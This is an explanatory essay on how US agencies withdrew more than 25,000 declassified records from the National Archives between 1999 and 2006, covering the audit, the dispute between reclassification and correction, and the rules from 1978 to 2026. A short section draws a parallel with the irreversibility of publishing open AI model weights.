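# The withdrawal of declassified records from US archives, and what it implies for published AI model weights

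## How classified records came to be open to the public

Between 1999 and 2006, US agencies withdrew at least 25,315 records from public access at the National Archives and its presidential libraries, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). Researchers had been free to read and copy these records, in some cases for years. The agencies said the records contained information that was still secret, or that another agency should have reviewed them before release. *Declassification in Reverse* (2006), by the historian Matthew Aid, had made the withdrawals public two months before the audit appeared. Most of the records were originally released through the declassification efforts of the 1990s, the largest the US government had ever attempted.

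### Classification and the officials who control it

Classification is the formal decision that government information needs protection from unauthorised disclosure for the sake of national security, meaning the national defence and foreign relations of the United States. Presidents, more than Congress, set the rules through executive orders, which bind the executive branch without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* traces these orders back to one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. The order in force during the removals was *Executive Order 12958* (published in the Federal Register), which President Bill Clinton signed on 17 April 1995. George W. Bush amended it in 2003, and Barack Obama replaced it in 2009.

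Under Clinton's order, an official could classify information only with written authority to do so, and only if the government owned, produced or controlled the information. The information also had to fall into one of seven categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, and foreign relations. The official had to judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe that damage. Information was classified as "Confidential" if the expected damage was neither serious nor grave, "Secret" if it was serious, and "Top Secret" if it was exceptionally grave. Officials could not use classification to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, and they were supposed to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about classifying it.

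Classified information stays classified when someone copies it into a new document. A State Department official who quotes a classified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate in a memo must copy the CIA's classification marking onto the memo. An agency's files therefore contain many secrets from other agencies.

Declassification is the authorised change of information from classified to unclassified. Clinton's order gave the power to declassify to the official who had classified the information (if still in the same post), that official's successor, a supervisor of either, and anyone the agency had authorised in writing. In practice, the power stayed with the agency that had first classified the information. Declassified papers are not automatically open to the public, because other laws, such as those on personal privacy or arms exports, can keep them closed.

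The National Archives and Records Administration (the National Archives) keeps the permanent records of the federal government, many of them at its research centre in College Park, Maryland, and runs the presidential libraries. Any researcher may request a box of records on the open shelves and copy its contents. Clinton's order told the Archivist of the United States, who heads the institution, to declassify secret records already in its holdings. Aid's statement that the National Archives has no classification authority, and so no control over the records in its custody, is therefore a little too strong where declassification is concerned. But the Archivist had to follow guides in which each agency listed what reviewers could release and what had to stay secret, so National Archives staff were applying the agencies' judgements.

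The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees classification across the executive branch. Clinton's order placed it in the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, but by the 2006 audit it belonged to the National Archives. Its director could inspect agencies' secrecy programmes on site and require an agency to declassify information it had classified in breach of the order, though the agency could appeal to the President.

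### The orders of 1994 and 1995

When Clinton took office, nobody knew how many pages of classified records the government held. Guesses ran as high as several billion, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Clinton took his first large step toward opening them on 10 November 1994, when he signed *Executive Order 12937* (1994), published in the Federal Register. The order declassified everything on an attached list, which was organized by record group, meaning the records of one agency or office. The list covered 43.9 million pages, of which 21.0 million dated from the Second World War or earlier and 22.9 million from after 1945. The largest entry was 9.5 million pages from the army's Mediterranean and European commands. Other entries included about 5.9 million pages from the army in Vietnam, nearly 1.3 million pages of reports compiled by the Foreign Agricultural Service between 1955 and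 1961, and 415,000 pages from the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence service. The Information Security Oversight Office estimated that the order covered about 14 percent of the classified material then in the National Archives.

The Clinton administration argued for months over declassifying records by list, without anyone reading the pages first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Lifts the Lid on 44 Million Classified Documents*, archives officials said that reviewing every page in thousands of boxes was physically impossible. Intelligence officials answered that bulk release might expose sources and methods, and they wanted a system to protect even secrets from before the CIA was founded in 1947. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Steven Aftergood, who edited a newsletter on government secrecy, wrote that review typically cost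 at least a dollar a page, so the bulk order had probably saved tens of millions of dollars.

The 1995 order turned one-off declassification into a general rule. Within five years, all classified information in records more than 25 years old with permanent historical value would be declassified, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". After that, each such record would be declassified no later than 25 years after the original decision to classify it. To keep specific information secret for longer, an agency head had to exempt it on one of nine grounds, for instance that it would identify a confidential human source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or reveal war plans still in effect. An agency head could also propose to exempt a whole series of files if nearly everything in it fell under one of those grounds.

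Presidents Clinton and Bush both postponed the deadline for automatic declassification. In November 1999, at the Defense Department's request, Clinton extended it by eighteen months, to October 2001, as Aid recounts. Bush's 2003 amendment gave the agencies another three and a half years to work through their backlog, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Revisions to Executive Order 12958 on Classified National Security Information*. When the auditors reported in April 2006, automatic declassification was still eight months away.

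The surge in releases came from agencies working under the threat of the automatic rule, and under a requirement to declassify at least 15 percent of the affected records in the first year, rather than from the rule itself. In Aid's account, the State Department and the Department of Energy moved fastest, while the Defense Department and the CIA pressed for a general retreat. Even so, the Information Security Oversight Office put the total at over one billion pages in a little more than ten years. That was almost four times the output of the previous fifteen years, or five to six times as many pages a year. Not all of it reached readers, because in 2006 archivists at College Park still had to prepare for the shelves some 450 million pages that agencies had already processed for declassification.

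A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, known as Restricted Data. The 1995 order did not apply to this information. The Department of Energy conducts its own search of the archives for Restricted Data and reports the results to Congress. The audit's count of 25,315 excludes the nuclear information withdrawn through that search.

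### Equity and referral

An agency's interest in information in another agency's record is called its equity. Suppose that in 1950 a State Department officer wrote an unclassified memo about buying foreign newspapers, and someone wrote a CIA official's name in the margin to show who should get a copy. Forty-five years later, a State Department reviewer examines the memo. The State Department can decide whether to release the text about newspapers, but the name is the CIA's equity. If the CIA treats its officials' names as classified, the State Department has no power to release it. Under Clinton's order, the reviewer had to send the memo to the CIA for a decision on the name, a step called referral.

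The auditors found many real papers much like this one, created without any classification and later withdrawn solely because a CIA official's name was on the distribution list. A reviewer could easily let such a paper through, because it has no secrecy marking, its subject is dull, and nobody outside the CIA would recognise the name. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the CIA's equity in a paper can't refer it to the agency.

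Reviewers could also fail to recognise another agency's information because that agency's connection to the record was itself classified, a possibility the order allowed for. In 1998 the Air Force and the CIA learned that papers revealing sensitive methods of collecting intelligence had been released to the public. Reviewers from several agencies, including the Air Force, had handled the papers without recognising the sensitive information. The auditors attributed this partly to the secrecy of the methods, since a reviewer who has never heard of a programme cannot spot a reference to it.

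Bulk review made these problems worse. When an agency opens a whole series of files without reading them, it also releases any information in which other agencies have an interest, and it can't refer that information to them first because nobody has identified it. The Department of Energy told the auditors that some collections on the open shelves, which other agencies had declassified in bulk without review, contained documents that still had classification markings. Reviewers who did read the files sometimes misinterpreted the guidance, especially in the first years, before agencies had the required training and procedures in place.

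Some errors were clerical. Reviewers marked their decisions by hand on paper tabs, and in one State Department collection of 55 boxes the letters on the tabs meant different things at different stages. "D" could stand for "deny" or "declassified", and "R" for "release" or "refer", which meant the opposite. As a result, some papers that the State Department and the CIA had meant to release stayed closed, and some that they had meant to withhold were opened to the public.

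Clinton's order set a deadline for opening hundreds of millions of old pages, but it also gave each agency a say over its own information wherever that information had ended up. These aims were hard to meet together. The 2003 amendment favoured the second by providing that only the agency whose information was at stake could let its classification lapse. This caused delays. Of the 450 million pages waiting at College Park in 2006, about 80 million were waiting for referral to another agency.

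### Errors the system expected

The auditors accepted some mistaken releases as a consequence of the 1995 order, which never required anyone to review a record before it became unclassified. Its drafters had expected agencies to manage risk and review only where necessary, so "it was never envisioned that there would be zero defects". Some records that still met the standard for secrecy would be released. Two safeguards were supposed to limit the harm. The information would be at least 25 years old, and most secrets become less sensitive with age. Agencies could also exempt their most sensitive series, such as the operational files of an intelligence service, so that nothing in them would open at 25 years without review.

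ISOO gave this account of the system's 1995 aims in 2006, after the trouble had started, so it had some reason to be forgiving. But the text of the order supports the account, since declassifying records without review cannot be free of error. The scale also made mistakes unavoidable. At one mistake per hundred thousand pages, a billion pages would include ten thousand mistaken ones, and no team of reviewers on a budget does much better than that.

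The Department of Energy, the CIA and the Air Force did not regard the releases as an acceptable margin of error. They held that the records should never have been on the open shelves, because the three agencies had not had the chance to review them as the order required. The auditors describe them as seeing themselves as "victims" of other agencies' practices. There is support in the order both for their position and for the view that some errors were acceptable. An agency that opened files in bulk saved its own time and money, while the harm from an overlooked secret fell on the agency whose secret it was.

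### Model weights

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide what to release and when. The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely. Others publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. A developer could also deposit the weights in an archive, which would keep them from the public for a set time, called a closure period, and then open them. Under Clinton's order, the closure period for most historical papers was at most 25 years.

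Agencies that regretted a release could have the original document taken off the shelf, though researchers might still have photocopies. A developer who regrets publishing weights can delete the file from its own site, but everyone who has downloaded it still has a complete working copy. The archives' experience is relevant to what happens when a mistaken release cannot be undone, and to how much more care the decision to release then needs.

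## What was removed between 1999 and 2006, and how it was discovered

### Nuclear information and 55 boxes

The removals grew out of a search for nuclear weapons information. According to Aid, Department of Energy officials worried that State Department papers and other files on the open shelves held unmarked information about nuclear weapons. On 17 October 1998, amid alarm over Chinese nuclear espionage, President Clinton signed a defence authorization act that included the Kyl-Lott Amendment, named after its two main sponsors. The amendment let Energy Department reviewers re-examine those files and remove such information. Their review was the first of ten re-reviews, or second security reviews of records already open to the public.

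By April 2006 the Energy reviewers had gone through more than 35 million pages. Aid put the nuclear information they removed at 5,508 pages, roughly one page in 6,000. Thomas Blanton directed the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents and is separate from the National Archives. He testified about the search at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, printed as *Drowning in a Sea of Faux Secrets* (2006). Citing a former head of the Information Security Oversight Office, he said that most of the mistaken releases concerned overseas sites where the United States had once kept nuclear weapons, rather than weapon design.

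The audit's total excludes the nuclear pages but includes other records found in the same search. Reviewers tabbed an estimated 2,164 records that seemed to contain other agencies' secrets, so that those agencies could be consulted. The Department of Energy objected to calling these withdrawals, since in its view it had only advised the National Archives to consult someone else. The auditors counted them because the National Archives kept them closed to the public in the meantime.

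In 1999 a separate problem came up with 55 boxes from the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's intelligence office. Researchers had been able to read them since 1995. Accounts differ on who complained first. Aid wrote that six agencies, including the CIA and the Justice Department, sent the National Archives a letter that autumn saying the State Department had opened the files without considering the agencies' own interest ("equity") in the information. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, lawyers at the National Archives spotted the mistakes. Both accounts may be true, because these were the boxes with the contradictory "D" and "R" tabs.

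The National Archives took all 55 boxes off the open shelves. The State Department reviewed them, and then the CIA reviewed them several times, marking more papers on each pass. By 2001 the CIA had marked 3,147 records, about twice as many as at first. It had considered keeping the whole collection closed, but chose to mark individual papers instead. Some of these contained no secrets, and the CIA marked them to disguise the ones it cared about.

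The whole collection closed to readers anyway. The National Archives was short of staff, so archivists left each box in storage until a researcher asked for it, then replaced each marked paper with a withdrawal notice, a sheet that stands in for the missing record. They finished the last of the 55 boxes in April 2006, the month the audit appeared.

### The ten re-reviews

According to Aid, the agencies argued that if one State Department collection contained such mistakes, nearly every other collection on defence, diplomacy or intelligence probably did too. They asked to search the rest of the College Park research centre. The National Archives settled the terms in classified agreements with the CIA in 2001 and the Air Force in 2002. Reviewers sampled boxes first, then read page by page whatever looked likely to contain a problem. By January 2006 they had sampled collections totalling 43.4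 million pages and read 6.1 million pages individually.

Other re-reviews began at the presidential libraries for separate reasons. The Information Security Oversight Office grouped the ten re-reviews into eight rows, and the table below does the same.

| Agency and collection | Years | Stated reason | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, referrals only | 1999 onward | Possible secrets of other agencies, found during the nuclear search | 2,164 |
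| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 2000–2001 | Processing errors had released classified papers | 3,147 |
| CIA, other collections (two re-reviews and five single records) | 2000–2003 | Searches made largely under the CIA's agreement with the National Archives | 780 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 2002 | Classified information noticed during a check for papers useful to terrorists | 134 |
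| National Archives, Kennedy Library (two re-reviews and a few single records) | 2002–2005 | Staff had exceeded their authority to declassify, or had opened collections without review | 816 |
| National Archives, George H. W. Bush Library | 2002 | Staff had misapplied the agencies' guidance | 318 |
| Air Force | 2002 onward | Papers revealed secret sources and methods of intelligence | 17,702 |
| CIA, "Internet collection" | 2005 | A researcher's online documents included some the CIA thought wrongly released | 254 |
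| **Total** | | | **25,315** |

The rows add up to the published total, though several figures are estimates. The auditors wrote "at least" because they could not rule out isolated withdrawals that nobody had recorded.

The Air Force accounts for 70 percent of the records. Its reviewers marked 4,449 records to protect the intelligence sources and methods that had prompted the search. They marked another 2,263 for referral to the Department of Energy and about 10,990 for referral to more than twenty other offices, some of them within the Air Force. So about three-quarters of the Air Force's total were records in which reviewers had noticed something else that might concern another office. Neither the Air Force nor the National Archives could tell the auditors how many of these referrals were about classified information and how many were about other restrictions, such as privacy.

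At the presidential libraries, the National Archives was largely checking its own staff's decisions. In July 2002, reviewers at the Kennedy Library went through nearly 200,000 pages and flagged 405 documents that the staff might have had no authority to release. The library sent all 405 to other agencies for a decision, but after a second review it withdrew only about half of them. It withdrew 612 more records after a later check of eight collections that had been opened without review. By April 2006, the library had returned 423 of its 816 withdrawn records to the public, in whole or in part.

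The Eisenhower Library re-review followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. While looking for papers that might help terrorists, librarians noticed possible secrets in 134 records that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles disaster response and civil defence, had cleared for release in 1994. The agency sent its own reviewers, who classified two of the records in full and the other 132 in part.

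The 2005 re-review began after the CIA learned that a researcher had put a collection of declassified documents online. The agency concluded that some of them should never have been released. Its reviewers went to the National Archives files the documents had come from, read about 50,000 pages and picked out 254 records. The CIA first reported that these records came to 5,000 pages, but the correct figure was 1,243. The first count had included papers that were never on the open shelves and others that earlier re-reviews had already marked.

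### How Matthew Aid noticed

Historians had seen signs of the removals for years. In December 2001 Warren Kimball, who chaired the State Department's advisory committee of outside historians, objected at a committee meeting to the reclassification of material already in the public domain. In March 2005 Steven Aftergood wrote in the magazine *Slate* that agencies had been "scrubbing public records" and pulling thousands of them for review. Aftergood (2006) recalled in *Reclassification Program at National Archives Exposed* that an official at the National Archives had disputed this.

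Aid had also noticed that the CIA removed three groups of records, about 100 pages in all, from its electronic database of declassified papers after he and other researchers had printed documents from it. He complained, without success. A database has no folder to hold a withdrawal notice, so the printouts were almost the only evidence that the records had been there.

Aid had evidence of the removals because he habitually reread files. He was a businessman who wrote history on the side, and he was working on a book about the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He told the House Committee on Government Reform that he had only one or two books on the agency to build on, so he treated its past as a jigsaw puzzle and kept returning to files whose importance he might have missed the first time. In autumn 2005 he asked for State Department files he had read in 1996.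 The boxes were no longer on the open shelves, and papers he had photocopied in 1996 were missing from them.

Aid's photocopies mattered a great deal because the withdrawal notices gave so little information. A reader who had never seen a missing paper could hardly guess what it was, but Aid could compare his own copy with the notice. Some notices were dated December 2005, probably because his own request had prompted archivists to process those boxes, although the dates must have looked like proof that removals were still going on. Archivists dated a notice when they processed the box for a reader, and the CIA had finished marking this collection in 2001.

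On 6 December 2005 Aid wrote to Michael Kurtz, an official at the National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office opened an audit in early January. On 27 January Aid and representatives of several groups of historians and open-government advocates met officials at College Park. The officials gave them figures for the removals, and Aid submitted a memorandum with 15 examples. On 17 February he and his allies wrote to the oversight office's director, William Leonard, asking for a full audit with a public report. Four days later the National Security Archive published Aid's *Declassification in Reverse* on its website, and the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page.

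According to testimony reported in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government's 'reclassification' concerns House committee* (2006), Allen Weinstein, who had headed the National Archives for about a year, apparently first learned of the programme from the *Times*. The CIA had told its oversight committees in Congress about the State Department boxes in June 2000, and had also told the Information Security Oversight Office. That office also received periodic briefings on the Air Force's search and intended to audit it, but did not begin looking at it until January 2006.

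### The missing papers

One example raised at the hearing concerned the Korean War. Twelve days before Chinese forces crossed into North Korea in 1950, an American intelligence estimate judged that Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950". Aid reported that the estimate was withdrawn from public view in October 2001. In May 1996 he had photocopied an April 1951 State Department memorandum about such estimates. The memorandum was in a file on the dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Korea, and Aid said reviewers had since removed nearly everything from that file.

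Anna Nelson, a historian at American University, testified that the CIA had published the same information in a 1994 volume, *The CIA under Harry Truman*, which she and her colleagues used in the classroom. She could only guess why the agency wanted it back. She suggested that it might be worried about current policy toward North Korea or might not want to be reminded of an old failure. She also thought the reviewers might not have known about the earlier release, which she said would be worse.

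Another of Aid's examples was a July 1948 memorandum complaining of delays in Project Ultimate, a CIA scheme to drop propaganda leaflets on Eastern Europe from balloons. The scheme went badly, and the CIA cancelled it after the State Department objected. The State Department had printed the memorandum in full in 1996 in its official series of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A third example was an April 1949 report on the Soviet atomic programme from the director of the CIA to the National Security Council. It showed how little American intelligence knew about the programme only months before the first Soviet test. The government released the report in 1989 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Aid copied it in 1996, and it was removed from the shelves in July 2005.

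Many of the removed papers were duller than these. Reviewers took an unclassified paper about translations from the Soviet encyclopedia and a confidential one about travel plans for 1959 from the State Department files. By Aid's count, eight of his 15 examples were in print in the State Department's series or its microfiche supplements, or were available in the CIA's database. One of them was still on the State Department's public website when the story broke, according to Nextgov's *Secret program reclassifies documents*.

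Aid's list contained mistakes. When the auditors checked the 15 examples, they found that 11 had been withdrawn, ten of them in the CIA's re-review of the 55 State Department boxes. They did not explain what had happened with the other four. These mistakes do little to weaken Aid's main claim, because the auditors found far more removals than he had. A more serious limit is that the 55 boxes supplied only about an eighth of all the withdrawn records, so the examples are good evidence about the CIA's work on those files but weak evidence about the Air Force's 17,702 records. Leonard told the House subcommittee that he had found "absolutely nothing" in the examples that justified secrecy, but that too is weak evidence about the Air Force's records.

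### The moratorium and the House hearing

The day after Aid's report appeared, the National Archives (2006) announced that an audit had begun several weeks earlier and would produce a public report within about 60 days. On 2 March, Weinstein announced that staff from other agencies could not mark any more declassified records on the public shelves for withdrawal on security grounds until the audit was complete (National Archives, *Archivist Announces New Steps in Response to Withdrawal of Declassified Records*, 2006).

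The moratorium stopped new removals but did not restore the records already withdrawn. The Air Force, which had just identified 200 more boxes of concern, had to wait. On 6 March Weinstein met the agencies, and they agreed unanimously to respect the moratorium. According to his *Congressional Testimony Relating to Information Access Restrictions* (Weinstein 2006), they supported a central declassification programme in principle, but many warned that they would find it hard to re-examine the withdrawn papers and also meet a 2009 deadline for declassifying old records.

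The House hearing took place on 14 March before a subcommittee chaired by Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, who called the programme an "arrogant and futile attempt to unwrite history". Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the full committee, asked who oversaw it and under what legal authority. The executive branch witnesses gave few answers, and much of the afternoon went instead to the "sensitive but unclassified" stamps that agencies put on papers that are not secret. Representative Dennis Kucinich asked the Energy Department's witness whether he knew that his department had been among the first to re-review released documents, and the witness said he did not.

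Leonard gave the best defence of keeping some old papers closed. Intelligence services recruit people to betray their countries, he said, and those people need to trust that their names will stay secret for decades, partly for the sake of their families. Nobody on the historians' panel argued that such names should be released. Nelson had served on the board that released the Kennedy assassination records, and she said it had protected some names and technical details while opening thousands of pages from the CIA and other agencies. The disagreement was over how many of the withdrawn papers contained such sensitive information.

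### Aid's total and the auditors' total

In February 2006 Aid reported that 9,500 documents, totalling 55,500 pages, had been removed from the shelves since 2001. Two months later the auditors reported that at least 25,315 records had been removed. Both figures are based on information from the National Archives, and they differ mostly because the removals were counted differently.

The Air Force's re-review accounts for 8,834 of the 15,815 records that separate the two totals, more than half. The National Archives at first told the auditors that the Air Force had withdrawn 8,868 records for reasons of classification. That number covered only boxes that archivists had finished processing, because nothing entered their database before then. The Air Force later supplied its own lists of everything its reviewers had marked, including papers in unprocessed boxes, and the number rose to 17,702.

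Most of the remaining difference comes from what each count covered. Aid's figure covered College Park since 2001, so it left out the presidential libraries, which account for 1,268 records. He discussed the 55 State Department boxes separately and put them at about 1,400 documents, while the auditors counted 3,147. The auditors also included the 2,164 referrals from the Energy Department's search, which that department did not regard as withdrawals. A more exact comparison is hard because the auditors did not reconcile their figures with Aid's line by line.

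Agencies also counted in different units. Some counted pages, some documents and some tabs, the paper strips that reviewers wrap around whatever they want removed. One tab could cover several documents, which archivists later separated. The auditors counted one record for each tab that led to a withdrawal notice, because the notice is what a reader finds in the file. These differences make the count for the State Department boxes especially uncertain. The audit team was first told that the boxes contained about 1,600 marked items, and the figure roughly doubled after archivists split the CIA's tabs. The auditors also wrote that the CIA's first pass had found only about half the final number, but they did not say how much of the increase came from each cause.

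Each department's share of the withdrawals depends on whether one counts documents or pages. In the National Archives' figures from January 2006, the State Department's files had lost 7,711 documents and 29,479 pages, about four-fifths of Aid's total for documents but only a little over half of the total for pages. The files of the Office of the Secretary of Defense had lost just 478 documents but 13,689 pages, about 29 pages per document. These numbers don't measure how much secret information was involved, since a record could count as withdrawn because of a single name in its margin.

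The audit also revised earlier accounts of who was responsible. The auditors attributed 4,181 records to the CIA's own re-reviews, about a sixth of the total and less than a quarter of the Air Force's share. Early coverage had concentrated on the CIA, and Aid had described it as leading the effort. The National Archives started three of the ten re-reviews itself, although Aid had presented it as having no choice but to comply. It did give way to the agencies on many occasions.

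### The agencies' case

Agencies that believed others had carelessly released their information thought they were repairing the damage. In June 2003, a CIA representative told the State Department's advisory committee that the CIA would stand by the decision if it had declassified one of its own documents by mistake, but wanted a chance to review CIA information that another agency had released without asking. The CIA therefore denied having "reclassified" anything. The American Historical Association (2006) reported Leonard's response that this might be technically correct, though others would find the reasoning strained.

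This account fits some of the re-reviews well. The Air Force's original 4,449 records concerned methods that earlier reviewers had failed to recognise, and the State Department boxes had reached the shelves through confusion. It doesn't fit the Eisenhower Library closures well, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency had itself approved the release of the 134 records it later closed. Aid thought the CIA had broken its own rule, since it had declassified the pages that disappeared from its database. Nelson also doubted the Energy Department's version. She had spent years waiting while agencies passed papers to one another for approval. She suspected that Energy officials had seen most of the documents before their release and had found nothing wrong with them until the espionage scandal of the late 1990s.

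## Reclassification versus correction of a mistaken release

The CIA's claim that it had not "reclassified" anything mattered legally. Until March 2003 the President's order prohibited reclassification, and the CIA finished marking the 55 State Department boxes in 2001. The CIA broke the order if that work was reclassification, but the prohibition did not apply if the CIA was only restoring protection to papers that had never legally stopped being secret.

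### What each act is

In its 2006 audit, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) defined reclassification as classifying information again after the government has declassified it and released it to the public "under proper authority". A release has proper authority if an agency entitled to approve it did so after consulting any other agency whose classified information was in the record. The definition excludes records that an agency declassified but never released, and leaked records, because nobody with authority declassified them.

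The other act has no settled name. *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?* (2015), Jonathan Abel's law review article on attempts to make released information secret again, reports that officials have called the National Archives withdrawals an "un-declassification". "Correction" is a plainer word for putting secrecy controls back on information that someone declassified without the authority to do so. In the government's view, such information was classified all along, and its time on the open shelves was an unauthorised disclosure.

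The agencies that withdrew records saw this as correcting a mistake. In their view, another agency had released their information without the authority to do so, and they could still take it back. An agency that regretted declassifying its own information could not make that argument, so withdrawing it would be reclassification. A researcher at the National Archives in College Park could not tell which had happened, because both left a withdrawal notice in the folder.

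### The agencies' argument

The agencies' case had three premises:

1. When a record contains another agency's classified information, its release requires that agency's consent.
2. The agency concerned never consented to the release of these records.
3. Information released without that consent remains classified, however many people have read it.

If all three are true, the agencies were protecting information that was already classified, and removing it from the shelves was not reclassification.

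The order's referral rule supports the consent requirement, but a reviewer did not always have to ask the agency about each paper. An agency could delegate its power to declassify, as several had done to the National Archives, and a release within the limits of that delegation was authorised even if nobody consulted the agency again. Agencies can also waive referral for some kinds of information. In July 2026, ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* announced new guidance on which historical information reviewers should refer to the State Department.

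The claim that information stays classified after an unauthorised release also has support, though the government put it in writing only in September 2003, two years after the CIA had finished with the State Department boxes. A directive that month stated that information declassified without proper authority "remains classified" and that agencies should restore markings and controls as appropriate. The auditors treated this as an existing rule, describing the distinction between release with and without proper authority as fundamental to Clinton's order and the orders before it. It is hard to see how a secrecy system could work otherwise. If any disclosure declassified information, a leaker could declassify a document by handing it to a newspaper, and a careless State Department reviewer could declassify the name of a CIA informant.

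The agencies had a weaker case on whether they had withheld consent, which depended on the individual record. The auditors found that agencies sometimes seemed simply to have assumed that a release was unauthorised. In some cases, the agency seeking to withdraw a record had declassified it itself.

The argument also does not show that any particular paper should be withdrawn. Clinton's order required officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer met the standard for secrecy. So an agency that proved it had never consented to a release had the right to make that decision itself, but it still had to show that the information met the standard.

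ISOO at first accepted the agencies' reasoning. When the CIA told the office in 2000 about its plans for the State Department boxes, ISOO concluded that they did not amount to reclassification because there had been many processing mistakes. That still seems right for papers that the State Department and the CIA had meant to withhold and that reached the shelves only because someone misread a tab.

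### The rules on reclassifying, 1978 to 2026

Presidents have reversed the policy on reclassification several times. Abel traces the first rule to Jimmy Carter's 1978 order, which barred officials from reclassifying documents that had already been declassified and released. Steven Garfinkel, a former ISOO director, told Abel that no particular incident had prompted the ban. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order reversed it, letting the President or an agency head reclassify information that needed protection and that the government could reasonably recover. George H. W. Bush kept Reagan's order, and Bill Clinton restored the ban in 1995.

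George W. Bush's amendment of March 2003 lifted the ban again, on three conditions:

- The head or deputy head of the agency had to decide personally, and state in writing, that reclassification was necessary for national security.
- The information had to be reasonably recoverable, which means roughly that the government could still get the copies back.
- The agency had to report the action promptly to the director of ISOO.

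The Information Security Oversight Office found that no agency reported a reclassification between that amendment and the start of the audit in January 2006. One report arrived after the audit began. The Air Force and the CIA were both withdrawing records during those years, but agencies that regarded their withdrawals as corrections had no reason to use the new procedure.

Obama tightened the conditions for reclassification in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under section 1.7(c), the agency head must approve each reclassification in writing, document by document, and the deputy can no longer do so. Reclassification must be needed "to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to the national security", whereas Bush's order had required only that it be necessary in the interest of national security. The government must also be able to recover the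 information "without bringing undue attention" to it, and the agency must report the action to the National Security Advisor as well as to ISOO.

ISOO gained a veto over the reclassification of records that the public has been able to use at the National Archives. The agency head notifies the Archivist, who closes the record while ISOO's director decides whether to approve. If the director refuses, the agency head can appeal to the President, and the record stays closed until the appeal is over. The rule favours secrecy during a dispute but gives the final decision to someone outside the agency.

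Obama's order was still in force in late summer 2026. ISOO's director named it as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and he also relied on it in a notice he signed on 17 August, ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026).

### Hard cases

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's closures at the Eisenhower Library were the clearest breach. The agency had cleared all 134 records itself in 1994, so it could not claim in 2002 that they had been released without consulting it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) therefore called the closures formal reclassification. Because Clinton's ban on reclassification was still in effect, ISOO provisionally judged the closure of all 134 records inappropriate, "even if they might have met the standards for classification".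 Reagan's order, under which the agency had cleared the records, had allowed reclassification under certain conditions, as did Bush's amendment a year after the closures. The Department of Homeland Security, which the agency had since joined, told ISOO it would open its own inquiry.

The CIA itself had apparently declassified about 28 of the 254 records in its 2005 search, in answer to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither the CIA nor the National Archives had spotted these earlier releases, which the auditors noticed in their sample before checking all 254 records. By 2005 the CIA could legally reclassify a released paper, but only its director or deputy director could make that decision, and the agency had not taken the required steps by the time of the audit. This looks more like poor record-keeping than an attempt to evade the rules, but it means the CIA had not reliably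 checked its own past decisions before concluding that a release was unauthorised.

The Air Force withdrew some documents that President Clinton had himself declassified in bulk in November 1994. Agencies get their powers over classified information from the President's orders, so an agency can hardly argue that a presidential declassification lacked proper authority because nobody consulted the agency. It might reasonably object that Clinton's list was too broad, but it would then be objecting to a properly authorised decision, and the rules on reclassification would apply.

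The Air Force's original search is a harder case, because its own reviewers were among those who had missed the secret intelligence methods. Those releases could be seen as ones the Air Force consented to and later regretted, or as mistakes, because a reviewer who has never heard of a programme cannot decide to reveal it. The auditors called the releases unauthorised without discussing the Air Force reviewers' part in them. That label seems fair where the secret belonged to an intelligence programme outside the reviewer's responsibility, but less convincing where the reviewer had the power to declassify the information and misjudged it.

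Neither definition fits the papers that were originally unclassified and whose only potentially sensitive content was a CIA official's name on the distribution list. The auditors wrote that the CIA classified these papers during its re-review, often about fifty years after they were written. Nobody had declassified them, with or without authority, because they had never been marked as secret. The CIA could answer that the name was sensitive from the start and that whoever wrote it in the margin should have marked the page, but in many cases nobody had treated the page as secret at the time.

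### How many reclassifications the auditors found

The auditors counted more than 162 likely reclassifications that broke the order, or 12 percent of the 1,353 records they sampled. They did not publish a breakdown, but the emergency agency's 134 records and the CIA's 28 add up to 162. The Air Force papers from the 1994 bulk order presumably make up the rest.

If so, the 12 percent is a poor guide to the withdrawals as a whole. The auditors examined all 134 of the emergency agency's records but only 403 of the Air Force's 17,702, so the emergency agency's records made up about a tenth of the sample but only about half a percent of everything withdrawn. Some of the CIA's 28 records were also outside the sample, since the auditors found them by checking the full set. The true number could still be well above 162, because the auditors expected more research to turn up further cases and often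 could not tell whether a release had been authorised.

### Why ISOO wanted the same safeguards for both

Establishing whether a release was properly authorized requires knowing when each agency reviewed the record, what it decided, which other agencies the record was referred to, and how and when they answered. The auditors found that the documentation of these steps was often inconsistent or incomplete, which delayed their work. The agencies had faced the same gaps when they chose records to withdraw.

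If strict rules applied only to reclassification, an agency could avoid them by assuming that a release had been unauthorised, and the missing paperwork would make that assumption hard to disprove. ISOO therefore recommended that its planned standards for re-reviews apply to both reclassification and the correction of mistaken releases. The standards were meant to make withdrawals rare, require agencies to work with the National Archives, and let either side challenge a decision. The auditors also wanted agencies to consider how far the information had already spread, which doesn't depend on whether the release was authorised.

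ISOO's regulation *Classified National Security Information* (2010) adopted only part of this recommendation. It placed new limits on corrections but kept them easier to make than reclassifications.

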